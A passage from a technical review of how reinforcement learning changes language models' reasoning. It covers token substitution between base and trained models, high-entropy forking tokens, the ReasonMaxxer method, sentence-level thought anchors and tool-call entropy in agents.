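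However, the procedure guarantees this match. Both models start with the same question. At each position, the base model writes its preferred token unless the trained model prefers a different one, in which case the experimenter inserts the trained model's choice. The result is the trained model's own greedy answer, so it would get the same score even if the two models disagreed on half of all tokens. The finding is that so few insertions were necessary.

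Akgül and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they inserted a token chosen at random from the base model's 20 most likely tokens at the same positions. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so changing the token there doesn't help by itself. But the comparison is weak, because the trained model usually preferred the base model's second most likely token, while most of the top 20 are poor continuations. Sampling the inserted token from the base model's probabilities would have been a fairer test.

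The other control used the trained model's most likely token where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, and the base model's token elsewhere. This doesn't guarantee the same output as the trained model, because the two models can also disagree where the base model is more confident. Accuracy still equalled the trained model's in the 7B GRPO pair, came close in the PPO pair, and was well above the base model's in the other two. The control replaced only 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens, so many of the useful changes lie at uncertain positions. However, entropy only determined which positions to change, and the trained model still supplied the replacement tokens.

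#### Substitution while the base model samples

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided the built-in match by sampling from the base model. Their main pair was Qwen3-4B and a version they had trained with GRPO. Where the two models' most probable tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's. Otherwise they kept the base model's sampled token, so the text could depart from anything the trained model would have written.

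On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model scored 10.0 per cent, the mixed procedure 18.4 and the trained model 19.3. The insertions recovered 90.5 per cent of the trained model's gain over the base model, with a 95 per cent interval of 77 to 109. On the MATH problems, they recovered between 86.5 and 106.6 per cent across three model pairs. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, or about 250 in an average AIME answer. The mixed procedure's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, so the insertions also changed much of the text that the base model wrote itself.

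One of the inserted tokens, "Alright", has a large effect by itself. It is the trained model's habitual opening, and every answer from the mixed procedure began with it. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and gave it no other help, its score rose to 13.2 per cent, a rise of about a third of the full gain. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the opening "Alright, I" produced only 11.6 per cent and repeated runs of the unaided base model varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent.

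They then added a control that Akgül and colleagues' test lacked. After the same opening, the base model used its own most likely token, instead of the trained model's, wherever the two models disagreed. This scored 14.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for the trained model's tokens. Most of the remaining gain therefore comes from the trained model's choices, and only a little from avoiding unlucky samples.

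Few of those choices look like turning points. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 insertions that changed the text, 74.7 per cent were ordinary wording changes, 11.8 per cent were mathematical formatting, and about 2.6 per cent were opening words, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered its score to 4.5 per cent, so the trained model's advantage doesn't come just from writing "Wait" more often.

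#### Swapping tokens in both directions

Meng and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers where the two models' token distributions differed strongly. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024. The token counts exclude swaps that left the text unchanged.

| Trained version | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
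|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained answers | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

The DAPO model gained about twice as much accuracy as SimpleRL, and the base model needed about seven times as many tokens from the DAPO model to match its accuracy. Most of the base model's substitute tokens looked plausible, but a few dozen of them were enough to erase SimpleRL's gain.

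Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, and they conclude that the gains accumulate over many decision points. This may be true, but the curve doesn't establish it. The average over many answers would also change gradually if each answer had a single decisive token in a different place.

### ReasonMaxxer: one round of training at uncertain positions

If reinforcement learning mostly reorders a few likely tokens, a much smaller training procedure might achieve the same. Akgül and colleagues built one, called ReasonMaxxer, which works as follows:

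1. Sample 20 answers from the base model to each of 150 mathematics problems, and keep 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers.
2. Mark the positions where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, usually a few per cent of all tokens.
3. Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, in one pass over the 1,000 remaining answers. The base model's own parameters stay fixed.

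The training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t\in D} A_i \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;+\; \frac{0.2}{|\bar D|}\sum_{t\in \bar D} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

Here D is the set of marked positions and D̄ is the set of all others. The method computes A_i, the advantage of the answer containing token x_t, as GRPO does. The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the base model's, and it keeps the probabilities of the unmarked tokens from moving far.

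Akgül and colleagues present ReasonMaxxer as free of reinforcement learning, but whether it is depends on the definition. At the start of training, the gradient of the first term is the policy gradient that GRPO would compute at the marked tokens. The main difference is that GRPO samples new answers after each update, while ReasonMaxxer samples all of its answers once, from the base model. Its results therefore help answer whether repeated sampling is necessary, but they don't show that a model can learn without credit from a reward.

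The table compares average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks with that of the best publicly released model trained from the same base.

| Base model | Base | Best released model | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of released model | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | 28.2 | $200 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 48.5 | 47.2 | $6,300 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9 | 46.1 | 46.3 | $600 | $5 |
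| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 43.6 | 44.0 | $103,000 | $25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 40.6 | 47.6 | $4,600 | $4 |

The costs for ReasonMaxxer were measured, but Akgül and colleagues estimated several of the others from published training scripts. Even if those estimates are several times too high, the difference is very large.

The accuracy comparison is less reliable. Akgül and colleagues measured 6.7 per cent on AIME 2024 for the released SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B. Meng and colleagues measured 25.5 per cent for what appears to be the same model, so Akgül and colleagues' tests may have underrated the competitors. Meng and colleagues also measured 44.8 per cent for the DAPO version of this base model, compared with 11.7 per cent for ReasonMaxxer in Akgül and colleagues' tests. The test settings differed, since the base model scored 8.2 per cent in one study and 1.7 per cent in the other, but this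 difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. ReasonMaxxer seems to match modest reinforcement learning runs, but nobody has shown that it matches strong ones.

The 7-point lead on Qwen3-4B has a similar problem. The released model scored 5.0 per cent on the AMC benchmark, far below its base model's 21.6, which suggests that its answers didn't suit the prompt or the checker. On the four benchmarks other than AIME and AMC, the released model averaged about 59 per cent and ReasonMaxxer about 57.

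Akgül and colleagues also tested parts of the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training only on the right answers gave 39.8 per cent accuracy on MATH, compared with 50.2 for the full method and 29.8 for the base model. The wrong answers therefore supplied about half the gain, which fits the cancellation between right and wrong answers in GRPO. Accuracy stayed high over a wide range of entropy thresholds. But they didn't report a run that trained on every token, or on a random few per cent of tokens, so the results don't show that choosing uncertain tokens made the method work.

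The first gains from training a base model may also be easy to obtain. In Zhang and colleagues' GRPO run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 7 to 41 per cent in the first 50 of 460 steps. Over the whole run, the share of answers without a valid final result fell from 40.8 to 2.7 per cent. So some of the improvement came from finishing answers in the required form, and a short procedure that takes little compute might achieve much of that.

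### The same uncertain positions after training

ReasonMaxxer finds its positions from the base model alone, which makes sense only if training leaves the model uncertain in mostly the same places. Wang and colleagues checked this in Qwen3-14B, which they trained with DAPO. They took answers written by the final model, computed the entropy of every token under checkpoints from different stages of training, and compared the positions in each checkpoint's top fifth by entropy.

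The overlap with the base model's top fifth was 98.92 per cent after 16 training steps, about 93 per cent from step 160 to step 800, and 86.67 per cent at the end, after 1,360 steps. The top fifths of two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 20 per cent. At the final overlap, roughly 270 of the 2,000 forking positions in a 10,000-token answer would be new after training.

When tokens were grouped by their entropy in the base model, those with higher entropy tended to gain more during training, while those with low entropy barely changed. This is partly expected, because the policy gradient is tiny where the model is already confident.

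Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In readable text, the preceding words determine most tokens, and the model has room to explore only where the pretraining text was unpredictable. Conventional reinforcement learning, by contrast, often gives every action the same amount of randomness.

Zhang and colleagues' results support this account. They marked the 10 per cent of positions where the trained model's probabilities differed most from the base model's, and tried to predict them from the base model alone. Base entropy and other simple measures of confidence ranked a marked position above an unmarked one about 95 per cent of the time. Where a position fell in the answer was almost no help. So pretraining largely determines where the model has choices, and reinforcement learning changes which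 option it takes.

Training doesn't always make the model commit to one option. In Wang and colleagues' run, the uncertain positions became more uncertain on average. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO model became much less varied, with 3.2 different openings in 16 answers compared with 15.6 for the base model. DAPO's higher clipping limit is a likely reason for the difference. Meng and colleagues compared two versions of a 7B model and found higher entropy at the changed positions with DAPO's limit of 0.28 than with 0.2.

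### Selecting old abilities or learning new ones

Some researchers conclude from such results that reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. One argument for this is that base models catch up given enough attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the trained model scored 19.8 per cent on single AIME attempts and the base model 10.3 per cent, but with 256 attempts per problem, each solved about 61.5 per cent of the problems at least once.

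That last comparison probably overstates the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Wrong answers aren't uniformly random, but the base model's answers vary more than the trained model's, so it has more chances to be right by luck.

Karan and Du (2025) make a related argument in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which introduces a way of sampling from the base model that favours answers with a high overall probability under that model. They report that single answers sampled this way were about as good as a GRPO model's on tests of mathematics, programming and science. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method with an 8,192-token limit, it recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain on MATH and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The base model's most probable answers to hard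 problems are evidently not correct often enough for the method to help consistently.

#### Experiments with known strategies

A cleaner test requires knowing which strategies a model has before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture of both, then trained each with GRPO on longer problems.

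The models with one strategy levelled off at about 60 per cent (forward) and 50 per cent (backward). The model with both reached at least 95 per cent, mainly because it learned to match the strategy to the type of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear, but reinforcement learning also reduced the mistakes models made after choosing the right strategy, provided that the training problems were harder than those used in fine-tuning.

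*OMEGA* (2025), a set of tests for new kinds of mathematical reasoning, provides evidence of a similar limit. Training produced large gains on individual skills, but these gains rarely carried over to problems that needed two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new solution strategy.

#### The case for new abilities

Meng and colleagues found that DAPO overturned some of the base model's confident predictions, as well as making small reorderings at uncertain positions. Where the two models' distributions differed strongly, about 5 per cent of the DAPO model's most probable tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Such changes were almost absent in SimpleRL, the weaker of the two trained models. Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare changes may matter for reasoning, but they didn't test them separately.

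Zhang and colleagues' mixed procedure solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, about six points more than the base model or the trained model alone. The trained model's choices may therefore help with problems that neither model solves alone in 256 attempts. The 95 per cent interval for the lead over the base model runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points, so that lead could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that training creates new reasoning paths.

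Other researchers claim that reinforcement learning does give models new abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, whose title states that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones, and *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, whose title states that prolonged training expands the boundaries of reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, however, treat composition as a form of improving existing strategies. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new skill.

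Comparing the base and trained models token by token can't settle whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems, because changes in probability multiply over a long answer. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It completes the solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Training only made an available option more likely at each step, yet nobody would have seen the base model solve the problem.

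## Whether a long answer contains only a few decisions

A solution with ten steps may take thousands of tokens to write. If the text between forks follows almost automatically, reinforcement learning has far fewer decisions to improve than the answer has tokens.

This argument is an inference from several findings, and none of the groups that reported them makes it in full. Wang and colleagues describe uncertain tokens as forks that steer the reasoning. Akgül and colleagues describe better reasoning as committing to the right branch at a handful of uncertain points. Neither group concludes that this shortens the horizon. Chai and colleagues do argue that grouping tokens shortens the horizon, but they mostly cut the text into runs of fixed length, regardless of where the forks are.

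### Whether the text between forks is an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced options in 1999 so that a learning agent could choose whole courses of action instead of single ones. *Hyperbolic Embeddings for Learning Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which an option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent can start the option
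- an internal policy, which gives the probability of each action while the option is running
- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

For a robot, "leave the room" might be an option that can start anywhere in the room, moves the robot towards the door, and ends in the corridor. A separate policy picks a new option whenever one ends. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options becomes a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies. The agent can then learn which option to pick without treating every small movement as a decision.

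In a written answer, an option might be "write 'Suppose' and continue until the next fork". Its initiation set is every prefix where the entropy exceeds the threshold and "Suppose" is plausible. Wang and colleagues set the threshold batch by batch, which complicates this definition slightly because whether a prefix counts as a fork depends on the other answers in the batch. A fixed threshold, such as 0.672, avoids the problem.

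The internal policy is the model itself, generating text as usual. But the text between forks is not all automatic. If a fifth of tokens are forks, the average run between two forks is only four tokens long. Nearly 30 per cent of the tokens in Wang and colleagues' census were neither forks nor near-certain, so one or two of those four tokens are typically somewhat uncertain. Options can have random internal policies, so this fits the definition. But if training also has to improve the choices inside the runs, it still has to assign credit to the tokens there, which options were supposed to make unnecessary.

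The termination function also fits, since token entropy depends only on the prefix and the model. The option ends with probability 1 at a fork and 0 elsewhere. But Sutton, Precup and Singh's result requires a fixed set of options, and training changes which tokens are forks. About 13 per cent of the forks had changed by the end of Wang and colleagues' run, so the set is nearly fixed over a few updates but not over a whole run.

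The text between forks therefore fits the definition, with some adjustments. But almost any way of dividing a text would also fit, including a cut after every fifth token. The useful question is whether cutting at the forks separates the choices that affect the outcome from the text that doesn't.

### How many decisions an answer of 9,644 tokens contains

After training on every token, Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model averaged 9,644 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME problems. The number of decisions in such an answer depends heavily on how "decision" is defined.

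One way to define a decision is by what a token does in the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens this way and compared them with the most uncertain 30 per cent of tokens. Most planning tokens were in the uncertain group, but fewer than 10 per cent of that group were used for planning. Most of the others only varied the phrasing. Fewer than 3 per cent of all tokens were therefore both in the uncertain group and used for planning.

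| What counts as a decision | Share of tokens | Number in 9,644 tokens | Average spacing in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forking token (top 20% by entropy) | 20% | 1,929 | 5 |
| Top 5% by entropy, as in most of Yang and colleagues' positions | 5% | 482 | 20 |
| Position where training changed which of the base model's top five tokens ranks first (Akgül and colleagues) | 1.03–3.96% | 99–382 | 25–97 |
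| Uncertain token used for planning | Under 3% | Under 290 | Over 33 |
| Cliff token (Ko and colleagues) | 0.44 per answer | Usually none, sometimes a few | – |

These numbers come from different models and different kinds of answer, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Researchers chose the 20 and 5 per cent cut-offs, which would produce 1,929 and 482 decisions in any answer of average uncertainty. Akgül and colleagues' percentages come from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answering MATH problems, and applying them to much longer answers to harder problems is an assumption. Ko and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen models among them answered with their long reasoning mode switched off.

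The cliff count also can't be scaled up with the length of the answer, because the squared changes in success probability have a fixed average total, which leaves no room for more large changes in a longer answer. About four in five of Ko and colleagues' answers contained no cliff token, and many of the cliffs they found were probably false positives. So an answer of 9,644 tokens may have about 1,900 places where the model could plausibly have written something else, but few or no places where one token made a large difference to its chance of success.

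### Arguments for a short horizon

The model has almost no choice at many positions in an answer. If about half of the tokens are near-certain, as in Wang and colleagues' count, an answer of 9,644 tokens contains about 4,900 such positions. Across all of them, the model would depart from its most likely token at most about six times on average.

Pretraining explains why these runs are so predictable. A language model can already finish a word, close a bracket and copy a number before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a robot has to learn how to leave a room before it can use that as an option. Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to criticize the entropy bonus, a common technique that rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. The bonus also makes the routine tokens more random, which their temperature experiment had shown can produce nonsense. They prefer DAPO's higher clipping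 limit because the tokens whose probability has risen most tend to be the uncertain ones.

Akgül and colleagues trained an adapter to copy the next-token probabilities of a reinforcement-learned model, using that model's answers to only 100 problems. The adapter had 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the base model. With the adapter, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH and GSM8K in all four pairs of base and trained models. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning leaves the routine parts of writing alone. But the adapter affects every token, so its small size doesn't show that the model makes few decisions.

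There is also some evidence that lines of reasoning diverge at uncertain positions. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) lists the tokens that appeared most often at branch points, meaning prefixes with several sampled continuations or high entropy. In mathematics, they included "let", "find", "solve" and "suppose", along with numbers and variables. In medical questions, they included symptoms, diseases and patients' characteristics. A model could plausibly be choosing a method or a diagnosis at these words, but the list doesn't show that the choices changed the outcome.

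*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) measures accuracy by generating part of an answer and then sampling several continuations from a chosen point in it. Some points led to much higher accuracy than others. On the 2025 AIME problems, points in the first fifth of a 2,048-token stretch did substantially worse than later ones. On the 2024 problems, 83 per cent of the chosen points were inside or immediately after a key reasoning step. These results support the idea that a few places matter more than the rest. But a later point has more finished work before it, so its higher accuracy may come from that work rather than from a choice made at that point.

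Finally, models of up to 8 billion parameters learned about as well when Wang and colleagues' mask left the runs of routine tokens out of the update. This evidence is weaker than it looks because those tokens have tiny gradients anyway.

### Arguments against a short horizon

Even if the forks are the only decisions, a 9,644-token answer has 1,929 of them, so the horizon is five times shorter but still very long. Counting only the top 5 per cent of tokens leaves 482 decisions. At the uncertain positions that Yang and colleagues tested, the best and worst plausible tokens differed by about 7 percentage points on average, which probably overstates the true gap. Hundreds of choices that each matter a little would be hard to learn from a single reward.

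#### Merging steps doesn't make success more likely

*The Variance of Thought* (2026) is a theoretical analysis that separates the number of samples needed to detect a fork from the number added by the text after it. The number needed to detect a fork depends on the policy variance, which is small wherever the model is nearly certain. The Gini dispersion, which is one minus the sum of the squared next-token probabilities, gives an upper limit on the policy variance. The average squared size of a token's gradient follows the same formula. The number of samples added by the text after the fork grows exponentially with the remaining horizon for every sampling method, including methods that branch at the forks.

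The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of getting each step right, and grouping the steps doesn't change the product. Finding a correct answer therefore depends on the success probability, not on the number of units.

A model's success rate also limits how many forks can be fatal. Call a fork fatal if the model is equally likely to take either branch and one branch always fails. Suppose the model solves a problem three times in eight, a success rate of 0.375. If every answer had to pass two fatal forks, the success rate could be at most 0.25. So nearly all of the 1,929 forks must be harmless, recoverable or uneven.

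Routine tokens can matter as well. If each of the other 7,715 tokens had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer, the model would get through all of them only 46 per cent of the time. Most slips are probably recoverable, but tokens can't be left out of the horizon just because each one is near-certain.

#### Later forks depend on earlier ones

The choice made at one fork changes the text that follows, and therefore which forks come later. Merging the tokens between forks reduces the number of choices in an answer, but most prefixes still occur only once, so training has to pool evidence across different prefixes.

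#### GRPO doesn't see a difference

A shorter horizon would also have little effect on GRPO. Let ω be a run of tokens. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is their sum:

$$\log \pi(\omega_\tau \mid s_\tau) = \sum_{t \in \omega_\tau} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

GRPO multiplies the gradient of each log-probability by the answer's advantage A. Since A is the same for every token in the answer, adding the gradients by single tokens, by runs of tokens or over the whole answer gives the same total. Only the clipping and the overall scale can differ. Chai and colleagues point out that treating a whole answer as one macro action is close to what GRPO does, so in that sense GRPO already has a horizon of one. The credit is noisy as a result, and relabelling the tokens as options doesn't reduce the noise.

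Options could help a method that estimates a separate credit for each decision. Wang and colleagues' mask removes low-entropy tokens from the update but gives all the remaining ones the same advantage, so its success isn't evidence that the model is learning over a shorter horizon.

### Sentences as decisions

If single tokens are too small a unit, sentences may be better. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled answers sentence by sentence to find the sentences with an outsized effect, which they call thought anchors. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. From 1,000 MATH problems, they chose ten that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The 20 answers averaged 4,208 tokens and 144.2 sentences.

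For each sentence in a response, one study sampled 100 continuations from just after the sentence and 100 from just before it. From the second set, it kept only those whose replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original, as judged by a separate model that compares sentences. It then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two sets. Filtering by meaning excludes mere rewordings, which can also produce high token entropy.

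Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, had more effect than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Planning made up 15.5 per cent of the sentences and doubt 14.0 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent for calculation. The result was similar for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same problems. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference, because it inflates this kind of measure most when few replacements differ in meaning, and that happened more often with calculations than with plans.

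In one example, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. Its success rate declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where it decides to convert the number to decimal. The conversion leads to the correct answer, which is 19 because the first 6 needs only three binary digits. Stopping the model after each sentence and demanding an immediate answer would not have revealed the importance of sentence 13, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation that followed.

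This is the best illustration of what an option might look like in a written answer. The paper describes sentences 13 to 62 as a series of chunks: a formula, its decimal value, the conversion to binary, the conflict with the earlier answer, and a check of each conversion. Six chunks in 50 sentences is about 240 tokens per chunk at this model's average sentence length, so an answer of 9,644 tokens would have about 40 chunks. But this estimate comes from one answer, and the chunk boundaries are based on which earlier sentences the model attended to most. Across the 20 answers, the correlation between that attention and a sentence's measured effect on later text was only 0.22.

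Bogdan and colleagues don't report how many anchors an answer contains. Planning and doubt make up about 43 of the 144 sentences, but a higher average for these categories doesn't mean that every such sentence matters. They looked only at the part of each answer before the model settled on a final result, and they describe the work as preliminary. One unsolved problem is that several routes may lead to the same answer, so that removing any one sentence has little effect.

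In their data, later decisions also depend on earlier ones. In an incorrect answer about the page numbers of a book, the model eventually rechecks how often the digit 4 appears in the hundreds place. An earlier sentence that totalled the 4s lowered the chance of this recheck by 0.22. Another, which calculated the difference between the 4s and the 8s, raised it by 0.23. Each estimate comes from at most 100 continuations per condition, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but clearly not every answer would include the decision to recheck.

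### Macro actions in training

Chai and colleagues tested larger units by training with them. Their macro actions can start anywhere and use the model itself as the internal policy, so only their endpoints need to be chosen. The researchers tried four rules for ending a run of tokens: after a fixed length, after a random length, at the end of a grammatical phrase, and before a token that would raise the run's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. The last rule is closest to the idea of forks, because a new run begins where the model writes something unexpected.

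They compared training with macro actions to ordinary PPO on summaries, dialogue, question answering and programming. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to write summaries, the macro-action method took 1,700 updates to reach the score that PPO reached after 3,700. Human judges preferred the macro-action summaries to PPO's in 74 per cent of comparisons for that model and 69 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one, based on 50 examples. In programming, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.48 per cent of problems on the first attempt with macro actions and 6.98 per cent with PPO.

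All four rules beat PPO. Fixed and random lengths gave the highest reward scores. The perplexity rule, which cuts the text at surprising tokens, scored lower and mainly improved fluency. For summaries, treating the entire answer as one action gave the highest reward score, and for dialogue, runs of ten tokens did. GPT-4's ratings favoured runs of five. If the benefit came from aligning the units with real decisions, one would expect the perplexity rule to have done best.

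Chai and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter horizon, but it more likely comes from the parts of PPO that macro actions change. They write the gradient as a sum over T tokens, each multiplied by the same reward, and argue that grouping the tokens into runs of n lowers the variance by reducing the number of terms to T/n. But grouping the tokens doesn't change the sum, for the same reason as in GRPO. In PPO, macro actions mean that the value network only has to predict the reward at the start of each run, and that clipping applies to the run as a whole. The estimated advantages were also smaller during their training, which suggests steadier updates.

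These tasks are very different from writing a 10,000-token mathematical answer. A learned model of human preferences provided the reward for the summaries and dialogues, and Chai and colleagues list step-by-step reasoning as future work.

### Tool calls as decisions

Decisions are easier to count in agents, which are language models that call tools such as search engines and read the results before continuing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the next token, a tool call, a proof step and a code edit among the possible actions. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) defines the decision horizon as the number of complete actions that fit into a given number of tokens. For example, 10,000 tokens hold 50 actions of 200 tokens each, but only five of 2,000.

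#### Uncertainty around tool calls

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured token entropy in one agent that used a search engine and another that ran Python code. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and more after search results than after Python output. It also tended to increase early in the reasoning, but stayed lower than after a tool result. Their training method samples extra continuations wherever entropy has risen enough since the beginning of the answer. They report that it beat methods that sample only complete answers, with half as many tool calls during training.

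This pattern would place an agent's forks just after its tool calls, but the rise in entropy doesn't show that the choices there are important. Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to the difference between the tool's text and the model's own writing. Any unfamiliar text might have that effect, even if every plausible continuation leads to the same result. *APPO* (2026) makes the same objection, that high entropy may reflect a choice of words rather than procedure. Its method therefore combines entropy with a second measure, based on how a token affects the likelihood of the text after it.

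Other measurements conflict on what uncertainty around tool calls means. In the pilot experiments of *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026), good tool calls often came with falling entropy, and the researchers used that fall as a reward. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports entropy for one model, Gemma-4-31B, answering questions from the MMMU-Pro benchmark in several harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

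| Harness | How entropy behaved |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Peaked at the first tool call, then fell, with similar curves for right and wrong answers |
| OpenCode | In wrong answers, rose until about the fourth call; from the sixth call on, higher in right answers |
| ZeroClaw | Higher in wrong answers than in right ones, with little tool use |

The same model on the same benchmark can therefore appear uncertain in different places, depending on the software around it. These entropies are calculated from only the most likely tokens, with probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, so they aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' figures.

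#### Credit for each action

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) provides the best evidence that the number of decisions matters. It introduces FACTOR, a method that assigns credit to each action and then divides it among the action's tokens. The paper compares FACTOR with a baseline that spreads one credit uniformly over the episode, using ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The last column below gives FACTOR's gain as a share of the baseline's failures.

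| Actions in the episode | Success, uniform credit | Gain from credit per action | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 94.2% | +0.4 points | 7% |
| 6 to 10 | 92.1% | +1.4 points | 18% |
| 11 to 20 | 88.4% | +3.4 points | 29% |
| 21 or more | 82.6% | +5.6 points | 32% |

Longer episodes leave more failures to correct, but the share of failures removed also rises, as expected if credit assignment gets harder with more actions. The results come from a single random seed. The researchers also sorted episodes by how many actions the agent took, so the long episodes may include different tasks for the two methods. Nobody has run the equivalent test for forks, which would compare the benefit of separate credit between answers with few forks and answers with many.

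A single tool call may also be too small a unit. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) groups neighbouring turns into spans of varying length when they appear to serve the same decision, then divides credit among the spans and among the turns within each span. It describes this as a semi-Markov abstraction, so the method is close to the options framework. However, it builds the spans from the turns of an interaction, not from token entropy.

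### A measurement that would decide the question

Whether a long answer contains only a few decisions depends on how evenly the changes in success probability are spread over its tokens. The squared changes add up to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability of success given only the question. If about ten tokens account for 90 per cent of that total, the answer contains only a few decisions. If it takes hundreds, the horizon is long even though most tokens are routine.

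Measuring this at every token would take too much compute. With 128 continuations per position, an answer of 9,644 tokens would require generating about 6 billion tokens. Measuring at every sentence is more practical and loses nothing on average, because the expected squared change over a sentence equals the sum of the expected squared changes of its tokens. If its sentences were as long as those in Bogdan and colleagues' answers, the same answer would have about 330 sentences and require generating about 200 million tokens.

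The size of the change would differ clearly between the two possibilities. For a question with a success probability of 0.5, ten sentences that share 90 per cent of the total would each change it by about 15 percentage points. If all 330 sentences mattered equally, each would change it by less than 3 points. The standard error of a difference between two estimates with 128 continuations is about 6 points, so a single set of continuations would make many sentences look like decisions when they are not. To avoid this, the experimenter would rank the sentences with one set, measure their changes with a second, independent set, and then average over a few dozen answers.

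Resampling token by token within the sentences that matter could then show whether the change happens at uncertain tokens or in the runs between them. If it happens mostly at a few uncertain tokens, the forks are the decisions. If it is spread across many tokens, cutting the text at forks is no better than cutting it anywhere else. Bogdan and colleagues' 20 answers already have 100 continuations for each sentence, so generating a second set of continuations for the same answers would be a first step that takes little compute.
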